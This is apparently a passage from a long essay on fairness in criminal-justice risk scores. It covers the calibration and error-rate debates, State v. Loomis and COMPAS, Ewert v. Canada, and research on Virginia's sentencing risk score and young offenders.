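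In the coin example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though the cut-off of 0.5 gives the two kinds of mistake the same weight in both rooms. The ratio also depends on the base rate and on how many people are close to the cut-off, so nobody can infer the weights from it.

Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it, and gives two possible causes. The data may be biased, which is a factual question that researchers can investigate. Or the tool may compound an earlier injustice, making someone worse off because of a wrong they have already suffered. This second possibility counts against a court only if the court has a duty not to add to injustices it didn't cause, a moral premise that many judges would probably resist. Hedden also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. He and Hellman disagree mainly about whether calibration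 is a measure of fairness.

Hellman proposes making the tools more accurate, if necessary by letting them use race to decide which other facts to count. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not Black ones. A tool that ignores race has to treat unstable housing the same way for both groups, and may overstate the risk for Black defendants who have moved often. Hellman argues that US law often allows this use of race, although developers tend to assume it doesn't.

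### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and colleagues ask which defendants a court should detain to prevent the most crime, and then how fairness requirements change the answer. Without those requirements, the best rule for public safety is a single risk threshold for everybody. Suppose a court instead detains white defendants with a risk above 50% and Black defendants with a risk above 70%. It will sometimes release a Black defendant with a risk of 69% and detain a white defendant with a risk of 51%. Swapping them would reduce expected crime while detaining the same number of people.

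"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" shows that several popular definitions of fairness require a different risk threshold for each race, which is why meeting them can greatly reduce public safety. It also shows that a rule that considers only safety can produce stark racial disparities.

The two rooms can show why equalizing false positive rates has drawbacks. If heads stands for reoffending, each room holds twice as many people, and a court detains everyone with a risk above 0.5, it detains 20 people in room B, 12 who would have reoffended and 8 who would not. The false positive rate is 8 in 20, or 40%, compared with 30% in room A. To lower it to 30%, the court has to release 5 of the 20, 2 who would not reoffend and 3 who would. Total mistakes in room B then rise from 16 to 17, and the false negative rate rises from 40% to 55%, further from room A's 10%. The 15 people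 still in jail could also object that they were no more dangerous than the 5 released.

This argument has a factual premise, that the scores measure the risk people care about, and a moral premise, that a wrongful detention is equally bad whoever suffers it. Long himself questions the moral premise. He thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them. Someone who accepts setting thresholds by weighing the harms of wrong decisions can therefore still reject a single threshold, though the size of the adjustment would depend on the harm and not on the gap in error rates.

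### Is the cost real?

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the factual premise. Studies of the cost of fairness count a prediction as wrong if it doesn't match later arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model can get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime, and it may even get better. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite national figures in which Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. Long agrees that COMPAS scores probably misstate the risk of a new crime for this reason, and that they should be corrected.

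Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then tested two fairness requirements on Broward data, using records of who reoffended within two years. One model had to rate equal shares of Black people and others as low risk. Another aimed at equal error rates. Adding up their counts for 1,244 people gives these totals:

| Model | Rated high risk | Reoffended but rated low risk | Did not reoffend but rated high risk | All mistakes |
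|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, no requirement | 300 | 231 | 90 | 321 |
| First test, equal shares | 23 | 421 | 3 | 424 |
| Second test, no requirement | 431 | 151 | 141 | 292 |
| Second test, aimed at equal error rates | 219 | 261 | 39 | 300 |

The equal-shares model only weakly supports their thesis. It made the groups equal by rating almost nobody high risk. It rated 14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others high risk, and missed 421 of the 441 people who reoffended. A county could get nearly the same result by releasing everyone without using the tool. Correcting biased arrest data is not an obvious reason to do that, though there may be other good reasons.

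The second test helps them more. Total mistakes rose by only 8, because 102 fewer false alarms almost offset 110 more missed reoffenders. That is an improvement for anyone who thinks a needless detention is worse than a missed offense. But they could also raise the ordinary model's cut-off, and a fair test would compare the two approaches. The error rates also remained far apart, with the adjusted model missing 51% of the Black people who reoffended and 72% of the others.

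They also report two findings about bias that call for caution. The first is that a simple regression widens racial gaps. COMPAS rated Black people high risk about 2.07 times as often as others, and the regression did so 2.66 times as often. However, the regression was trained on data that included COMPAS scores but no record of who reoffended, so the result shows how a model can exaggerate the racial gap in another tool's scores, not how it treats arrest data. The second finding is that being Black in itself raises a person's score by 12% to 19%, after matching or weighting people to make the groups similar. But their list of variables includes no count of earlier arrests or convictions, which probably explain part of the difference.

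Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a fairness requirement could correct too much or too little. Their conclusion holds if the correction is no larger than the bias in the arrest data, but they concede that the average size of that bias is difficult to calculate. The same uncertainty weakens the opposing argument, because any estimate of the crimes a fairness requirement would cause also comes from arrest data.

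### Inequality outside the formula

Other critics think the problem arises before anyone chooses a measure of fairness. According to Hellman's summary, the law professor Sandra Mayson argued in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that past and present racial inequalities in crime and arrests will produce unequal results under any method that predicts crime from existing information. Even an accurate forecast will therefore be unequal. Better data would help with biased arrests but not with real differences in offending that come from poverty or segregation. The factual claim is hard to dispute, but it leaves open the moral question of whether a court does wrong when it acts on a forecast that is true only because of earlier wrongs.

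In *Fairness Deconstructed* (2021), Movva argues that work on fair algorithms ignores the social setting of the tools and the flaws in crime data, and suggests that data scientists should study the causes of inequality instead of building risk tools. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that the measures of fairness conflict because people look only at the moment of decision. They could also ask why the groups have different base rates and why so much depends on the score. If a high score got a defendant a ride to court instead of a jail cell, a higher false positive rate would do far less harm and might even be welcome.

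Green's *Algorithmic Realism* (2026) extends this into advice for people who build such systems. He wants data science to change from a formal discipline focused on mathematical models to a practical one focused on real-world problems, and he sets out steps for making that change. The proposal is attractive, but it mostly shifts the disagreement to the question of which real-world problem to solve. People who disagree about whether jail or release is the bigger problem will disagree about that too.

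Hedden accepts that society may be unjust but doubts that the algorithm is the place to fix it. He compares the problem to that of a city with bad traffic and inequality. A charge for driving at rush hour reduces traffic but burdens poor drivers more. He thinks the city would do better to keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners than to write exemptions into the charge. Similarly, a court could keep using an accurate score but change how it responds to it, while the government deals with the causes of crime.

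Hedden knows that his argument works only if someone will actually cut the taxes. A company that sells risk scores can't reform policing, and a county can't pass national laws. When no other remedy is available, he says, there can be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm. In practice, he and Green may disagree more about which reforms are politically possible than about justice.

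### Whether to predict at all

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reject systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then use those predictions to make decisions about them. They describe recurring flaws in these systems: the records measure something other than what officials care about, the people a tool learned from differ from the people it judges, and individual lives are hard to predict. Even a correct forecast doesn't show which response would help. For example, a judge may know that a defendant will probably miss a court date but not whether jail or a text message reminder is the better response. Wang and colleagues think anyone who wants to use such a system should first have to show that it avoids these flaws.

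Most of these objections are factual, and some may not apply to a particular tool. A deeper objection is moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, that others were treated better, from non-comparative ones, that the treatment was wrong regardless of how anyone else was treated. Equal error rates can resolve only comparative complaints. Someone who is jailed despite posing no danger has little reason to be comforted that the court makes the same mistake equally often with other groups.

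The usual reply is that judges predict too. A magistrate who sets bail because a defendant seems dangerous is making a forecast. Without the software, magistrates would still make these forecasts, but there would be no record of how they reached them. Their forecasts may also be less consistent than the software's, as the disagreements among the Houston magistrates suggest, and the fairness measures would still conflict.

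This is a strong reply to anyone who would remove the tool and keep the hearing as it is, but it has no force against someone who would stop detaining people for what they might do. Megan Stevenson, in a passage that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, argues that if unequal false positives are troubling, they give reason to question any use of risk to restrict liberty, with or without a formula. Long thinks false positive rates do not measure fairness, but he also thinks the fairest course is probably to abolish most pretrial detention.

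A court can release everyone charged with a minor offense without forecasting anything. Employers find it harder to avoid forecasting, because choosing among applicants nearly always involves a guess about who will do the job well. An employer who wanted to avoid guessing could hold a lottery among everyone who meets the minimum requirements. A trial task would still require a forecast, but it would at least be based on the applicant's own work.

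## State v. Loomis: sentencing with a secret formula

Eric Loomis went to prison after a judge cited his COMPAS scores, and he argued on appeal that judges should never consider such scores at sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the scores but limited how they could use them.

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five crimes. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to using a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to consider them when choosing a sentence. The sentence could not exceed 17 and a half years, the maximum for the two crimes he admitted.

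Judge Scott Horne ordered a presentence report, which gives a court background on the defendant. The report included COMPAS charts showing Loomis at high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison anyone. At the hearing, Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

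Loomis asked for a new hearing on grounds of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He objected that he could not check the secret formula's accuracy, that the score applied statistics about a group to him, and that the formula took his sex into account. Horne replied that he would have given the same sentence without the score. No justice voted to overturn the sentence.

### What a defendant can check

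Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which US Supreme Court justices found that a judge had violated due process by basing a death sentence partly on information the defense never saw. The Wisconsin court thought the comparison imperfect, since Loomis and Judge Horne saw the same COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's record, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could have corrected any wrong answer, or pointed to other facts that made the score look too high.

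This protects a defendant from a wrong entry but not from a bad formula. If the figure of 12 arrests is right but the formula gives arrests too much weight, Loomis has no way to find out. The justices knew little more about the formula than he did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that they repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She also called it a mistake for the court to refuse to let Northpointe file a brief about its product.

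The research the court reviewed was mixed. A New York study found COMPAS satisfactory, while a 2007 review for California's prison department could not recommend using it on individuals. A later California study found that the COMPAS scale for general reoffending met the usual standard of accuracy but the one for violence did not. Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own population.

Manchanda and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett, think criminal courts should avoid formulas that are secret or too complicated for people to follow. They say these formulas raise serious constitutional concerns and have not proved better than simple ones. They prefer a formula with a few additions, subtractions and multiplications whose factors and weights anyone can see. They would also keep a human in charge to correct wrong data and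 respond to unusual circumstances. Their study of bail hearings in and around Houston supports keeping that human role. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fit none of the good simple rules. The researchers checked a sample of these decisions by hand, and all of them involved a recording error, charges from outside the county or details missing from the data.

The case for openness is stronger because the secret formula seems to add little accuracy. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS, and in the Broward data a model using two facts did too. Secrecy serves the company's commercial interests but doesn't help the defendant, and a state can build its own tool, as Pennsylvania did. Publishing a formula would not settle which facts should count. People can still object that Pennsylvania's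 tool adds a point for being male, but they know that it is one point out of 18.

### Judging a person by a group

Wisconsin judges have to fit each sentence to the individual. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, compared COMPAS to the way insurers sort drivers by risk, and Northpointe's guide describes risk assessment as predicting the behavior of groups. The state's corrections department acknowledged that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age, and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offense.

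The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. But it thought a score considered alongside other facts gives the judge more information about the individual. It expected judges to disregard scores that don't fit the person, as corrections staff were supposed to do in about 10% of cases.

Loomis's objection to being judged by how similar people behave is hard to limit to software. A judge who sees 12 arrests and concludes that a man will probably offend again is also relying on what people with long records tend to do. The objection is stronger when the prediction uses facts that a person did not choose, such as being young, or when the score replaces the defendant's own explanation at the hearing.

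The court allowed judges to use a score to move low-risk people out of prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determinative factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

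- the weights are secret because the company treats them as its property;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the comparison group is national, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
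- the tool's intended use was in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

### Considering a score without relying on it

These limits are difficult to apply together. The score may inform a judge's decision about whether a defendant can live safely in the community but may not determine whether he goes to prison, and these are often the same decision. Horne cited the score as one of his reasons for ruling out probation.

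Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, which said that judges may consider COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not rely on it, meaning depend on it. Suppose a judge imprisons anyone whose risk of reoffending she puts above 60%. She estimates a defendant's risk at 55% from the rest of the file, and a high COMPAS score raises her estimate to 65%. The score was not enough by itself, but he would have received probation without it. The judge broke the rule if "determinative" means that the result would have been different without the score, but not if it means that the score was sufficient by itself.

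The court can't consistently want the second meaning, because that would forbid every use of the score that changed a sentence. Yet it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because Horne said the score hadn't changed it. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing what does due process require* calls this logic a troubling paradox. If a score is acceptable only when the sentence would have been the same without it, there is little point in showing it to the judge. A judge can consider a score that doesn't change a particular sentence, but if judges give scores any real weight, they will change some sentences over many cases.

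Horne's assurance is also weak evidence because he gave it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people find it hard to know what they would have decided without information they had already seen. According to *Algorithmic Injustice* in The New Atlantis, some judges have admitted to reporters that they gave longer sentences because of the score. Comparing similar cases decided with and without a score would be a better test than asking the judge.

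Using the score also risks counting a defendant's record twice. Horne said the score reinforced his conclusions from Loomis's record, but COMPAS scores depend largely on that record. Abrahamson would have required judges to explain on the record a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance. That would make double counting easier to spot, but judges can't say much about the strengths of a formula they haven't seen.

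Maine's highest court allowed a score a larger role in State v. Gauthier. According to *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020), the court treated a high score as an aggravating factor in the case of a man sentenced to 60 years for murder.

### Sex as an input

Because the formula was secret, the two sides in Loomis could not agree on how COMPAS used sex. Loomis argued that it treated sex as a risk factor. The state said that men and women took the same assessment, and that the software then compared each person with a reference group of the same sex. Without deciding who was right, the court held that using sex made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on sex in sentencing him.

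But the two methods can have opposite effects. Adding points for being male raises men's scores relative to women's. Comparing women only with other women can give a woman a score of 8 because she is risky for a woman, even if she is less likely to reoffend than a man with an 8. In the Broward data, women were less likely to reoffend than men with the same score, whatever the cause. The court approved the use of sex on grounds of accuracy without knowing how the formula used it.

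There is better evidence that leaving sex out can hurt women. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) studied 14,310 federal offenders, as summarized in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. Probation officers scored the offenders with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which omits sex and helps officers plan supervision rather than sentences. The tool predicted arrests well for both sexes, but men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. Among people with "moderate" scores, the chance of reoffending was 52% for men and 37% for women. *Comparing meters to yards*, a study of 241,596 young people in ten states, also reports that such tools often put girls and women in too high a risk category.

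Suppose officers closely supervise everyone whose risk is above 45%. If they read the scores separately by sex, they will closely supervise men with moderate scores but not women with the same scores. If they use a single risk estimate for everyone with a moderate score, and it is above 45%, they will closely supervise both, although the women's actual risk is below the threshold. Skeem and colleagues recommend reading the scores separately.

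A man with the same record as a woman can then complain that officers treat him more strictly because of what other men do. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar complaint in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), when it struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had statistics to support the difference, but the court thought they were too weak to justify it. The court based its decision on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Loomis cited the case but had not claimed an equal protection violation, so the Wisconsin court did not rule on that question.

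Accuracy alone can't justify using sex, because the same argument would let a tool add points for race whenever that improved its predictions. The federal tool did not raise this question about race, because its scores meant about the same risk for Black and white offenders. Skeem and colleagues cite a more limited defense of using sex, that women may fairly receive lighter sanctions for their lower risk as long as men's sanctions are proportionate to their crimes and records. On this view, men get no more punishment than they deserve, even though women get less than they deserve. This answers a man's complaint that his punishment is excessive, but not his complaint that a woman was treated better because of her sex.

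### Tools not tested on Indigenous prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools that Canada's federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools' developers had built and tested them mostly on people who were not Indigenous. Officials had considered results from some of the tools when deciding on his security level, his requests for escorted leave and whether to recommend parole. His expert witness thought that cultural differences probably affected the scores, but could not say whether the effect was tolerable or profound.

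An appeals court ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools were likely to give false results. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges held that he did not have to prove this. A statute required the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. The service had known about the concern since 2000 and had done no research on these five tools, although it had tested others and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. To keep using the five, it had to at least study whether they worked differently for Indigenous people, and depending on the results, it might have to change how it used them or stop. The two dissenting judges thought the statute covered factual records about a prisoner, not the validity of tests.

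Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population either, but its court asked only for a warning. A warning doesn't tell the judge how far the score might be wrong, which research could show. But the Canadian duty came from a statute. Like Loomis, Ewert lost his constitutional claims, in his case partly because nobody had shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. Even after his statutory win, he would still have to go back to court to challenge any particular decision about him, according to a case summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff.

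### The law after Loomis

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, according to Brookings, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts. Iowa's courts came close to deciding the same question. The Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018) records that an appeals court had found that a judge abused his discretion by considering risk tools that no statute or rule specifically authorized. The appeals court had split 5–4, according to Iowa Appeals.

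The Iowa Supreme Court ruled on Gordon's case and two others in December 2018. According to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018), the court left the constitutional question undecided because the defendants had not raised it properly at sentencing. Justia's *State v. Guise*, a summary of one of the other two cases, instead reports that the court found no due process violation. It adds that the court threw out the ruling that judges lacked legislative authority to use the tool.

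The US Supreme Court has not ruled on the issue, so what a judge may do with a score in 2026 still depends on the state. When the Wisconsin court surveyed the states in 2016, Kentucky's legislature had already told judges to consider risk assessments, while other states allowed them without requiring them. Indiana's highest court said in 2010 that a score may help a judge decide how a person serves a sentence but not its overall length. Pennsylvania's newer score is not meant to increase the punishment.

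## Virginia's sentencing score and the treatment of young offenders

Virginia's judges had been receiving risk scores at sentencing for 14 years when the Wisconsin court ruled on Loomis's case. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article on how judges use these tools, Virginia was the first state to include such a score in its sentencing guidelines. Virginia's formula is public, so the main question is how judges use the score, and much of the answer concerns age. Young people reoffend more often than older people, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

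### How the score works

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission built a risk score to identify those offenders to divert. It tried the score in six judicial circuits and introduced a revised version statewide on July 1, 2002.

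The commission based the score on the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders and designed it to predict a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. The inputs were the type of offense, any additional offenses, age, gender (which Loomis objected to in Wisconsin), employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, prior felony convictions, and prior adult incarcerations. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more prior incarcerations added 9. The commission set the cutoff so that the lowest-scoring quarter of offenders fell below it, then raised it by three points in 2004. A revision in 2013 dropped employment and marital status.

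The score applies only to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets. If the score is below the cutoff, the cover sheet has a check next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just under the usual sentencing range. This means probation or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison, and no incarceration for someone facing jail.

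Virginia judges can ignore the recommendation. They must give a written reason for a sentence outside the guidelines, but the usual sentence and the diversion both count as within them, so a judge who rejects a diversion doesn't have to explain why.

The commission built a separate tool for sex offenders with the opposite purpose. It can only make the recommended range harsher, by raising the top of the range by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with higher scores.

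### Why youth counts both ways

Stevenson and Slobogin, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, describe how youth lowers a person's blame, because young people are more impulsive and more easily influenced by their friends, but also raises the predicted risk of another crime. A judge who knows both facts can weigh one against the other, but a risk score can hide how much of the risk comes from age. If a judge reads that a 19-year-old is "high risk" and takes this as a sign of bad character, she may give him a longer sentence because of his youth, which would normally have led to a shorter one.

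Stevenson and Slobogin found that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for violence, according to San Quentin News' *Risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders*. Their argument is strongest for a secret formula like COMPAS's. Virginia's judges can find the points for age on the worksheet, but some know little about the tool. In a survey described in Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), 29% of the judges said they were "very familiar" with it, and 22% said they were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar.

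If the commission had left age out, more young people would have qualified for diversion, but the score would probably have predicted reoffending less well. Because the cutoff was meant to select a fixed quarter of offenders, some lower-risk older people would have lost their places to higher-risk younger people. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much blame should matter compared with risk.

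### What happened after 2002

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined how the score changed sentences and reoffending. Virginia did not introduce the score at random, so Stevenson and Doleac had to find fair comparisons in the court records. Researchers later did introduce bail scores at random in Dane County, Wisconsin.

Stevenson and Doleac first compared people whose scores were just below the cutoff with people just above it. The two groups should be much alike, except that only those below the cutoff get the recommendation for diversion. The researchers found no sign that officials had manipulated scores to get people below the cutoff. Offenders just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so judges did respond to the recommendation. But judges followed it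 in only 44% of the cases where it applied, and they diverted 16% of the people above the cutoff without one.

This comparison can't show whether sentencing as a whole changed. For that, Stevenson and Doleac compared people eligible for a score with people convicted of other felonies, before and after July 2002:

effect of the score = (change among eligible people) − (change among ineligible people)

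Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general move toward harsher sentences. To study age, they calculated this effect separately for people under 23 and for older people, then took the difference. The method assumes that the groups would have followed similar trends without the score, and nothing in the years before 2002 suggests otherwise.

A revised version of the article came out in 2024. The table compares the 2019 figures with those in the published article's *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac 2023). Where the appendix tests several versions of an estimate, the table gives the range.

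| | 2019 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences just above the cutoff, compared with just below | 23% longer | 23.5% longer |
| Change in the share of eligible people incarcerated | +0.3 points | +1.0 point |
| Change in their average sentence | +3% | +4% |
| Change in the share with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +1.0 point | +0.8 points |
| Rise in incarceration for people under 23, relative to older people | 4.2 points | 3.9 to 4.9 points |
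| The same, if judges had always followed the score | 15.6 points | 7.6 to 15.8 points |
| Change in incarceration for Black people relative to white people, if judges had always followed the score | +3.8 points | −2.3 to +3.4 points |

Neither version shows the drop in incarceration that Virginia wanted. The small increases in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance in the 2019 version and are not clearly different from zero in the published one. Reoffending didn't fall either. It rose by 1 point in the 2019 version, which was statistically significant, and by 0.8 points in the published version, which was not. In the appendix, which covers the three years after release instead of after sentencing, new convictions rise by a statistically significant 1.6 points. New felony charges over the same period show no clear change, so the evidence that the score made things worse is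 weak, but there is no good evidence that it made people safer.

Average sentences surprisingly didn't fall, even though the recommendation could only reduce them. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning. After Virginia introduced the score, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of people with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest, although the guidelines didn't call for any increase.

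Something similar happened with the sex-offender tool. It could only raise the recommended range, but in the 2019 study, sentences for rape fell by about 24%. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, by Stevenson and Doleac, also reports that sentences for rape fell, while those for sexual assault rose sharply. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gives a judge some protection if someone given a light sentence commits another crime. That could explain the shorter sentences for rape, though the sentencing data can't confirm it.

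The nonviolent score also lost influence over time. Its effect at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and mostly indistinguishable from zero after that. The share of low-risk people whom judges diverted gradually fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

### If judges had always followed the score

The 4-point rise in incarceration for young people is relative to older people. The score shifted some incarceration from older to younger people, while the total stayed about the same. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if every judge had followed the score. In the 2019 version of the paper, the simulated increase in incarceration for people under 23, relative to older people, was 15.6 points, nearly four times the actual increase. Their simulated sentences grew by about 45% relative to those of older people according to the results, or 53% according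 to the introduction.

The published version shows that this estimate depends on how "following the score" is defined, and its appendix tests four definitions. Under the one with the smallest effect, low-risk people who face prison get a year in jail instead, low-risk people who face jail avoid it, and everyone above the cutoff keeps their actual sentence. Incarceration of the young rises by 7.6 points relative to older people. Under the definition with the largest effect, every low-risk person avoids jail and prison, and everyone above the cutoff gets the average sentence for their score and guideline range. This is very close to the 2019 simulation and produces almost the same number, 15.8 points. Part of the larger figure therefore comes from removing the leniency that judges showed to some young people above the cutoff. In all four versions, though, the young do worse relative to older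 people than they did under real judges.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the score would also have reduced incarceration. Three of the four definitions support this, with drops of 7 to 19 points, but the fourth produces a rise of 5 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the simulated reduction came with slightly more reoffending, which they consider consistent with what the legislature wanted. A legislator who mainly wants fewer people in prison might accept this trade-off, but one who thinks prison is especially bad for a 20-year-old might not.

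### Race

The score does not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classified as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration contributed most to the gap, followed by employment, gender and marital status. Using employment and marital status is hard to defend to anyone who thinks a sentence should reflect what a person deserves, because having a job or a spouse has nothing to do with blame.

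A gap in scores doesn't necessarily widen the gap in sentences, because judges may already have been treating the two groups differently. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial disparities, but the 2019 estimates were too imprecise to rule out a 12% relative increase in sentences for Black defendants. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the score, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This is concerning, but those judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and Stevenson and Doleac hesitate to generalize from them.

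The effect of always following the score is even less certain. In the 2019 simulation, Black defendants' incarceration rose by 3.8 points relative to white defendants', a statistically significant result. In the four published simulations, the change in incarceration ranges from a small relative decrease to a small relative increase, and none of these differences is significant at the usual 5% level. One of the four shows a significant relative increase in sentence length, of roughly 17%.

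### Mercy or mistake

Stevenson and Doleac think the judges who departed from the score often had other aims. Their best evidence is that judges consistently favored the young. In the 2019 data, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert people under 23 than older people with the same score and recommended sentence, whether or not the score supported diversion. In the published appendix, people under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than comparable older people did, even after an adjustment for a second risk score that used exact age and race. This leniency fits a long tradition of treating young offenders differently. Every state has a separate justice system for children, and several have special rules for offenders in their early twenties.

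Leniency toward the young also helps explain why reoffending didn't fall, since age was one of the score's best predictors. The score's limited accuracy probably contributed too. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, it reached only 0.58. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with more information reached 0.59, so a more sophisticated formula would hardly have helped. Prediction was difficult partly because the score compares people with similar offenses, who are harder to tell apart than a mixed group of defendants.

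Sentencing data alone can't show that judges were being merciful. If a 21-year-old and a 45-year-old have the same total score, the 21-year-old probably has a shorter record, because 13 of his points came from his age. A judge who looks only at records will give him the lighter sentence, and will appear lenient toward the young without having considered age. She may be ignoring age on principle, or not know that it predicts reoffending. Adjusting for the recommended sentence, which depends partly on the person's record, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Judges may also know things missing from the files, such as whether a young man has a family ready to take him in.

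The racial results are another reason for caution. By the same method, Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than white defendants with the same scores and recommended sentences. If consistent departures show what judges value, this pattern must too, and few people would call what it shows a legitimate aim of sentencing. Judges may be pursuing goals that the score leaves out, but those goals can be bad, and a judge may not be aware of them.

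Prosecutors also influence these decisions. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the two sides have already negotiated. A departure from the score may therefore begin with a prosecutor's offer, which the judge then approves.

In late 2017, researchers mailed a survey to all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges, and 85 replied. About eight in ten thought that sentences for drug and property crimes should take account of the risk of reoffending as well as blame, so few rejected prediction entirely. But according to figures that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge compared using the score to going to a psychic.

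Many judges gave a practical reason for not diverting people. Seven in ten said alternatives such as drug treatment were less than adequate in their area, and three-quarters said having more alternatives would change how they sentenced. A judge who sends a low-risk person to jail because the nearest treatment program is full has not misjudged the risk, and may fully share the legislature's aims. In 2016, individual judges diverted anywhere from 7% to 85% of the low-risk people they sentenced.

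Requiring judges to give reasons would make these explanations easier to tell apart. Six in ten judges thought that having to justify a refusal to divert in writing would lead to more diversions, but two-thirds opposed the requirement, some because of the extra paperwork.

### When a departure counts as an error

Many studies of prediction tools count it as a mistake when a judge jails a lower-risk person and frees a higher-risk one. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and co-authors, which estimated that using an algorithm to decide bail could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. Such estimates assume that judges are trying only to prevent crime or missed court dates.

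Suppose a judge jails anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 40%, but raises that threshold to 50% for people under 23. She frees a 20-year-old with a risk of 46% and jails a 45-year-old with a risk of 42%. Jailing the 20-year-old instead of the 45-year-old would reduce expected crime, as a similar swap would under separate thresholds by race. A researcher who considers only crime would therefore call her decision an error, but that assumes the 20-year-old's youth should not count.

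Cofone and Khern-am-nuai take the Virginia study as evidence that a score built around a single target can get in the way when a court has several aims. They are right, but this doesn't show that judges predict well. A judge can be deliberately lenient toward young offenders and still be bad at predicting which of them are dangerous. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Rambachan (2024), who made weaker assumptions about what judges want and still estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

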